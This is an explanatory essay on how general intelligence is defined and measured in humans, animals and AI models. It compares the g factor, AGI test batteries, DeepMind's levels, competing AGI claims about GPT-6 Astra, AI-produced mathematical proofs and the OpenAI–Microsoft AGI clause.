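This factor depends little on which tests are used. Versions of *g* derived from separate batteries of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. But Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses 50 of them.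 Two tests chosen at random will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, although none of the abilities is general. Another explanation is that abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books.

*g* also describes a population, not any one person, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. If a village consisted of identical clones who could all cook, sail and do algebra, they would all get the same score as each other on any given test. There would be no differences to correlate, and so no *g*, however many things each clone could do.

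### General factors in other animals

According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers have reported a general factor in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes the search for such a factor as generally successful, citing Judith Burkart and colleagues (2017) among others. In mice tested on five learning tasks, the first factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variation. *A Modular Mind* gives a wider range for mice, 23% to 44%, and *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gives 30% to 60% for animal studies overall.

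These figures look much like the human ones, but the standard for finding a *g* factor is low. As *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* explains, researchers often call a factor *g* if every task contributes to it positively and it accounts for more than 30% of the variation. With five tasks, an average correlation of only 0.125 is enough to reach 30%, and a mouse's result on one task would then be almost useless for predicting its result on another.

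If every task in a battery depends on learning to associate a cue with food, the general factor may measure only that kind of learning. People may rely more on working out rules, so a factor of the same size could have a different cause in mice and in humans. In song sparrows, the results gave two factors instead of one.

Comparing whole species can also mislead, because one kind of monkey might beat another on every task just by being less afraid of the experimenter. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* therefore argues for comparing individuals of the same species, in this case small monkeys called cotton-top tamarins. Even a factor found this way needs checking against something outside the tests. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* calls the common factor in dogs only a statistical construct until someone has validated it.

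Some scientists reject a general ability and think the mind consists largely of specialised modules that evolved separately. Brain damage provides some support for this view, because it can impair one ability and spare others. That pattern is hard to explain if a single ability does everything, but it is compatible with Thomson's overlapping abilities. A mind can therefore be partly modular and still show a positive manifold.

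### Is there a general factor in AI?

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger factor than psychologists usually find in humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found the same with newer models, as did Krakauer.

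| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, some of them the same model at different settings | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figures are high partly because the models come from different years. If a school gave the same tests to children aged 5 to 15, almost all the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor.

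Other reasons are that companies train their models on much of the same text and know which benchmarks customers will look at. The benchmarks may also be too similar to one another. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because they would expect such intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

Krakauer thinks the general factor hides growing specialisation. Once it was subtracted, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models improve at one kind of task at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. When five benchmarks count about equally towards the general factor, each model's leftover scores have to cancel out, so the remaining correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The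 few positive correlations are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and advanced science questions, and between school arithmetic and writing code.

Studies also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites one that found three and another that found eight, and notes that the number depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Zhu's own rule, fixed in advance, gave a single factor. Zhu then used each model's scores on other benchmarks to predict its score on benchmarks of paid work. The average of those other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though those fitted the data less well. So one number captures most of the differences between current models on current benchmarks. That is useful for choosing between models, but even a perfect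 general factor would not show that any of them could do everything a person can.

### Ten domains, ten points each

The alternative is to test each ability separately. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three layers. *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, are at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory to some extent.

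Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used the theory to build a battery for AI. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. A system can earn up to ten points in each of ten domains, and 100 points means AGI. These were the results in October 2025:

| Domain | Example of what it tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
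| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just given | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
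| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this a jagged profile, since GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but cannot store a new memory. They deliberately left out physical abilities, so even a system with 100 points might be unable to tie a shoelace. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that CHC theory also includes smell, touch and control of movement.

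Full marks are a demanding standard for people too. One sample question asks for the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal to 1. Many well-educated historians would not get the answer (4). Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 points represents mastery of everything in the battery rather than what a typical graduate can do.

These scores are more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rates newer models on a single scale of capability, where GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. The higher score confirms that Claude Fable 5 is better overall but can't show whether it has a better memory.

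Some of the domain scores are surely out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong". Astra has since worked out the rules of whole games on ARC-AGI-3. Yet adaptation is worth only one point out of 100, the same as recognising letters and words. Chollet sees the ability to learn something unfamiliar as nearly the whole of intelligence, so he could hardly accept this weighting.

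The human theory does not settle such choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that testers choose the weights, the rules about memory and how to add up the scores. The rules about memory could change a model's score by several points. Hendrycks and colleagues object when developers make up for missing memory by feeding a model very long texts, and call such workarounds "capability contortions". It is less clear how they would score a harness that saves the model's notes and returns them the next day.

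### What a gap in ability should cost

Adding up the points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 50% in each of two domains, while another scores 90% in the first and 10% in the second. Both have an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 50%. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, lowers the uneven system's score to 30%, and the harmonic mean lowers it to 18%. The even system stays at 50% under both.

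| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 30% | 18% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines all three through a single formula:

Mean = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

This gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58% (the total that Hendrycks and colleagues first announced), and GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%.

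Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest one limits the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, comparing a mind to an engine held back by its worst part. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

The 24% figure depends heavily on how Fourati handles GPT-5's score of zero in memory. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16%. Replacing it with 1% would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the overall figure to about 36%. No measurement of GPT-5 supports one replacement over the other. If the memory score rose to 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

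Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on the second version of ARC. But these percentages come from different tests with different scales, so their similarity is weak evidence that 24% is right.

An excellent mathematician who was born deaf might score close to zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean in Fourati's measure would then rate them as having little general intelligence. The measure is most useful for deciding whether a system can do work that needs all ten abilities, but much important work doesn't need them all.

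### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide general intelligence into ten parts, but not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Executive functions include planning and resisting an impulse. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others.

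This list does not treat mathematics and reading as separate faculties. It leaves speed and a system's propensity to behave in certain ways for separate measurement, speed because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score and have no domain for metacognition. Both teams drew on decades of psychology research, which evidently does not dictate a single list.

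Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so a memory made of saved notes could presumably count. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then report what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. For instance, a system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning. So far they have published profiles only of imaginary systems, and they say attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests.

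They suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, and the difficulty depends on the strength of the general factor. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, about one in eleven would be. Most people also have jagged profiles, though usually much less extreme than GPT-5's.

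### Are people general?

All these batteries treat human ability as the model of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake. Evolution made people good at what helped them survive, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easier to us than chess but are harder for computers. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better. People also can't navigate by echoes as bats do. The paper argues that we overlook such gaps because we judge generality by the tasks we can do.

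Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

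They are right about all possible problems, but "general" rarely means covering all of them. A general hospital doesn't treat animals, but we still call it general because it treats a much wider range of conditions than an eye clinic does. Similarly, a chess engine plays chess better than Carlsen but is less general, because he can also hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn a new card game, and the engine can do none of these.

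Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem covers every possible problem, including those with no pattern to learn, so it does not rule out one system being good at the many real problems that have patterns in common. A general system can also make specialised tools when it needs them, as Astra did when it wrote programs to solve mazes.

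One proposal would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to learn to surpass people at anything important that they do, and to do useful things that they can't. The main measure would be how quickly a system learns new tasks. This definition doesn't treat human abilities as the limit, and the measure, like Chollet's, rewards learning over stored skill. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, just as Hendrycks and colleagues decided that adaptation was worth one point.

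## Do today's AI systems count as AGI?

Even if everyone agreed on which abilities matter, they would still have to decide how much ability is enough. This became a public dispute on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At a press briefing before the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

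In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman guessed that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This claim was looser than the headlines suggested. Bauschard notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI.

Huang was blunter but less consistent. According to TechSpot, he had already claimed in March that AGI was here, then called the milestone senseless on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make his claim false. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are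 coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post.

### Which tests had nobody run?

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) set Astra's results beside tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. They include:

- **The Imitation Game**, Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation as a person would.
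- **The Lovelace Test**, in which it has to produce something that its designers can't account for from its design.
- **The Coffee Test**, in which it has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee.
- **The Robot Student Test**, in which it has to take university courses and earn a degree.
- **The Employment Test**, in which it has to do the jobs people do for a living.

For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison has evidence only from earlier GPT models, not Astra. The AGI Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The results it lists come from tests of reasoning, computer use, browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which shows whether Astra could control a robot well enough to make coffee.

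Astra has not failed these tests, and a machine may be generally intelligent even if it never makes coffee. Which gaps matter depends on the definition of AGI, and neither Brockman nor Huang gave one.

### Most economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI has to be highly autonomous and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Read literally, that work includes nursing, cooking and building houses. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) described a less demanding version, in which AGI does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. This version excludes physical work such as building houses, and it requires AI only to match humans.

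Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that such definitions don't specify whether the human to beat is the best person at each task, an average one, or someone chosen at random. "Most" is also ambiguous. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests weighting jobs by pay. In his Economic Turing Test, an AI agent passes if an employer would hire it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted this way, he would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

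Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on whether work is measured by number of jobs or by wages. Suppose a town has 20 programmers and lawyers who earn $200,000 each, and 80 cleaners, carers and drivers who earn $40,000 each. An AI system that could replace only the programmers and lawyers would do 20% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 56% of the wages ($4 million of $7.2 million).

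The published results fall far short of what either calculation needs. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, all tests of practical work on a computer. These scores are shares of points or tasks, so they don't show how many occupations Astra could take over or whether it would do better than the people in them. David Rein, who evaluates AI models at the research organisation METR, made a similar complaint early in 2025. He told Science News, for *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, that companies' benchmark results are reasonable for comparing models but reveal little about their abilities in the real world.

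The autonomy of today's systems is also in doubt. Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers are becoming more like managers, who supply vision, judgment and feedback. If programmers at OpenAI still have to supply these, the company's systems are not yet highly autonomous, even at the work they do best.

Astra therefore did not meet the charter's definition on the evidence available in September, and Bauschard reached the same conclusion. The models released since then are stronger, but higher benchmark scores can't replace a comparison across occupations. If physical work counts, they are still far from the charter's threshold.

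### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's researchers tried to avoid a single threshold. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed rating AI systems both by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. Their scale has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
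| 3. Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A modern chess engine, for example, is superhuman but narrow. To be a Competent AGI, a system has to reach the second level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, though it can be much better at some tasks and worse at others. That level is measured against people who have the skill in question, so the standard for translating Spanish is the median person who can translate Spanish. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI.

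The best models of late 2026 have surely moved beyond that level. They program, translate, summarise and do mathematics better than most people who have those skills, and GPT-6.2 has matched the human baseline for learning small games. They still misread pictures that most people read easily, but the definition allows for some weak areas. Competent AGI therefore seems a fair description of these models, if the tasks they do well are most of the tasks that matter.

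That condition is hard to check because, as Fletcher and Khan observe, the scale does not specify which tasks should count or how to choose a fair sample of them. A tester who sampled mainly from school and university exams would probably rate the models as Expert or higher, but one who sampled from a week of ordinary office work, which includes half-finished projects and unstated expectations, might not.

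Others use the word "competent" for less capable systems. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester believes that the first stage of AGI, as it defines it, has begun. A system at this stage works within one domain under close supervision, and can notice gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. Such a system would hardly be general by DeepMind's standard, and it could not be highly autonomous by OpenAI's.

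### A well-educated adult with a notebook

GPT-5's 57 out of 100 is still the latest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery, so nobody can say how close Astra or its successors come to the well-educated adult the battery uses as its standard. Their scores would depend heavily on whether they can store memories, which GPT-5 could not do.

Brockman cares whether an AI system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he considers the form of its memory a detail. He told Stratechery that letting a model write things down in a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, and they test each underlying ability separately because a system can often complete a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks.

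A person with severe amnesia who writes everything in a diary may keep every appointment and satisfy her employer, but her neurologist would still find that her memory had not recovered. If written notes like hers count as memory, the newest models have probably closed much of the gap since GPT-5. Otherwise, they may still score near zero on memory, and no gain in mathematics or reading could bring their total to 100 points.

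### Learning as efficiently as a human

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence of efficiency, but the evidence that it can acquire any human skill is much weaker. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but a score on grid games doesn't show whether an AI system could learn as much from the same practice.

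ARC Prize does not describe Astra as AGI, and is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 covers only a specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general. His point is a good reason to doubt any claim of AGI based on one score, even a perfect one.

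### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus prefers a list of achievements. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- Watch a new film, follow its plot and summarise it accurately.
- Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
- Write short biographies without inventing facts.
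- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
- Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
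- Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide whether AI has succeeded. If it has, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity chosen by Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If it hasn't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The bet favours Brundage only if the chance of success is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%, so he was evidently very confident.

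On the day Astra appeared, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. An unsigned summary on the website 0dev, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he later credited Astra with one or two, but this is weak evidence. Either count is far below the threshold of eight. A judge could reasonably be more generous and, for example, count Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 toward the video game task, but the games in that test are small and wait for the player to move, unlike most video games.

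The list is also harder to satisfy than most definitions of AGI. Marcus and Brundage took it from two essays in which Marcus set criteria both for AGI and for "intelligence on par with leading humans". Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that completed only the other seven would fail. Very few people could write a Pulitzer-winning book, and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks general intelligence. Completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, but failing to do so would be only weak evidence against it.

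### Did AGI arrive years ago?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived well before Astra. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he separates generality from level of ability, as Goertzel does. He considers the first large language models general, though barely articulate, and contrasts them with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He suspects that predicting the next word of a text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt almost anything.

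This argument explains why language models differ from chess engines, but being able to attempt almost anything is a low threshold. Someone who answers every question in a quiz and gets most of them wrong has shown range without much ability. Early language models did somewhat better than that. On DeepMind's scale they were Emerging AGI, the lowest level, so much of this dispute is about whether that level should be called AGI.

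In *Nature* in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues also argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. According to Fletcher and Khan, Elon Musk alleges in his case against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

Two of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI long before OpenAI existed disagree. Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But few people could do everything that a leading AI researcher can, so a system that did it all faster would exceed an ordinary human standard. Goertzel is apparently looking for originality, which many definitions don't require.

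Joscha Bach objects to how today's models learn. He argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a human brain and would learn and reason better than we do, despite having read far less. His complaint about data resembles Chollet's view that developers can produce skill by supplying enough data. But a machine that learns better than people from less reading would be superhuman, so people would fail this test too.

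### What the mathematical breakthroughs change

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checkers.

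Hardly anyone expected an apparent AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the evening before the news whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. In September, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. In late November, according to *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI posted, within five hours of each other, separate proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of efficient computation.

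These are extraordinary achievements, but most definitions of AGI give them little weight:

| Definition | What the results change |
|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Little directly, because few people prove theorems for a living |
| Levels of AGI | Higher performance in one field, with no change in breadth |
| Well-educated adult | Nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics |
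| Learning as efficiently as a human | Unclear, because no person has solved these problems to provide a baseline |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Perhaps one or two tasks, depending on the judges |

The ten tasks are affected most. OpenAI used Astra to convert the Navier–Stokes solution into a form that a computer could check. This is close to the last task on the list, but that task covers proofs in general. The Riemann proof could count as a Nobel-worthy discovery if the judges accept mathematics as science and decide that Alpöge's part was small enough. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that people still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and must interpret the results. That also counts against calling the systems highly autonomous.

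The results come from different systems. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, so it can't support the claim that Astra is AGI. The Riemann proof came from another company. It weakens Goertzel's complaint about AI in general, since neither he nor anyone else had proved the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that Astra has the spark he found lacking.

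The Riemann proof also shows that a system can solve a problem without giving people an explanation they can follow. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why. This need not matter under definitions based only on results, but it makes the proof less impressive to anyone who thinks intelligence includes explaining a solution to others.

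Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, makes the strongest case that the proof matters beyond mathematics. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Marcus had predicted in September that Astra would do best where answers can be verified, so the two partly agree. It is still uncertain how much valuable work can be verified as readily as a proof, which a computer can check line by line. A school, for example, may need years to find out whether a new way of teaching reading was a good idea.

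### What has depended on the label

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Its partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed its changes:

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
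| July 2019 | OpenAI plans to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
| 2023 | An undisclosed agreement ties AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI |
| April 2026 | Payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress |

The $100 billion was the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Accountants could check this figure, which was an advantage in a contract. But it was useless as a definition of intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a very popular narrow product, while a brilliant general system could lose money if it cost too much to run.

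Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which OpenAI could have used to change or end Microsoft's rights. Under the October agreement, OpenAI had to submit any declaration to a panel for verification, and Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived first. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first.

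The panel had little time to act before the terms changed. Under the new terms, announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, though Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era four months later, Microsoft's rights were no longer at risk from such a statement, and no panel had to review it.

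OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which agreed to invest up to $50 billion, may include a similar condition. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report that $35 billion of the investment would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. According to GeekWire, the published filing mentions a milestone, but the companies blacked out its description. An unsigned page on the website Mentat quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denying that the company still makes deals that end at AGI.

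OpenAI's charter also commits the company to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it if the project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. If Brockman is right that AGI is here or one model away, at least one of OpenAI's rivals has probably come that close too. But no outside panel decides when the commitment applies, and OpenAI can dispute whether a rival is close or shares its values.

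OpenAI's April 2026 principles give AGI less prominence than its charter did, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In them, OpenAI expects to sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment depends on finding such a problem, so it could apply even without agreement that AGI has arrived.

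## Why do the criteria disagree, and could one definition replace them?

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often agree about what the latest models can do. The same is true of disputes about intelligence in bacteria, plants and wasps. The table below applies the five criteria and the three single measures to the eight cases. Under a criterion, "yes" means the system meets it, or at least some species of that kind do. Under a measure, "yes" means the system counts as intelligent to some degree. "Depends" means the answer changes with how we read the criterion or where we draw the boundary of the system.

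| Case | Recognises its environment | Has goals | Acquires energy | Cooperates | Uses tools | Legg and Hutter | Wang | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Plant | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Depends | No |
| Digger wasp | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Crow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
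| Ant colony | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | No |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | Yes | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends |

No two columns are the same, and only the adult human gets a yes in all of them. A generous reading would remove some of the differences. For example, if responding to a chemical counts as recognition, every case passes, just as every case gets some score from Legg and Hutter's formula. But in 24 of the 28 pairs of columns, at least one case gets a yes in one column and a no in the other, so settling the doubtful cells would not make those columns match.

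Counting how many criteria each system meets doesn't help either. The AI agent meets two, the same as a plant and one fewer than a bacterium. That score depends more on how many of the criteria suit living things than on the agent itself.

### Five choices behind the disagreement

The digger wasp meets the criterion of tool use. This matters a great deal if tool use is a constitutive criterion, but very little if it is only an indicator, because the wasp's routine is so fixed. To separate constitutive criteria from indicators, Bakshi treats a feature as a requirement only if a system without it would fall short of general intelligence in some substantial range of tasks. Bakshi also requires support from at least two independent fields and merges overlapping requirements, which reduced a list of 30 candidates to 23. The test is useful, but it depends on a starting definition, which for Bakshi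 is the capacity to gain and use skills in any area, given enough time and information. Someone who started with survival would probably include acquiring energy as a requirement.

The chess engine is intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures success, but not by Chollet's, which measures learning. Other researchers measure energy use or a profile of abilities. Even learning can be measured in more than one way. Chen gives the example of two students whose ranking as learners depends on when the test ends. One learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, while the other starts slowly but is faster over the last 10%.

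The crow's result under Chollet's measure depends on the comparison. He compares systems on tasks that matter to people. A crow can learn only a few of those, but it would do very well compared with most other birds. IQ scores are also comparisons, because 100 is the average for the people on whom the test was standardised. Chen cites findings that average performance has risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, so test makers have to keep resetting the scale. If the rise is 10 points, answers that scored 100 in one generation would score only about 90 in the next.

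Whether the ant colony cooperates depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is a single ant, it cooperates with its nestmates. If the system is the colony, that cooperation is just how its parts work together, and we would have to look at how the colony behaves towards other colonies. Chen imagines a person inside a robot that is extremely strong, fast and precise. The robot lets the person solve many more problems but surely doesn't make them more intelligent, so Chen draws the boundary around the person alone.

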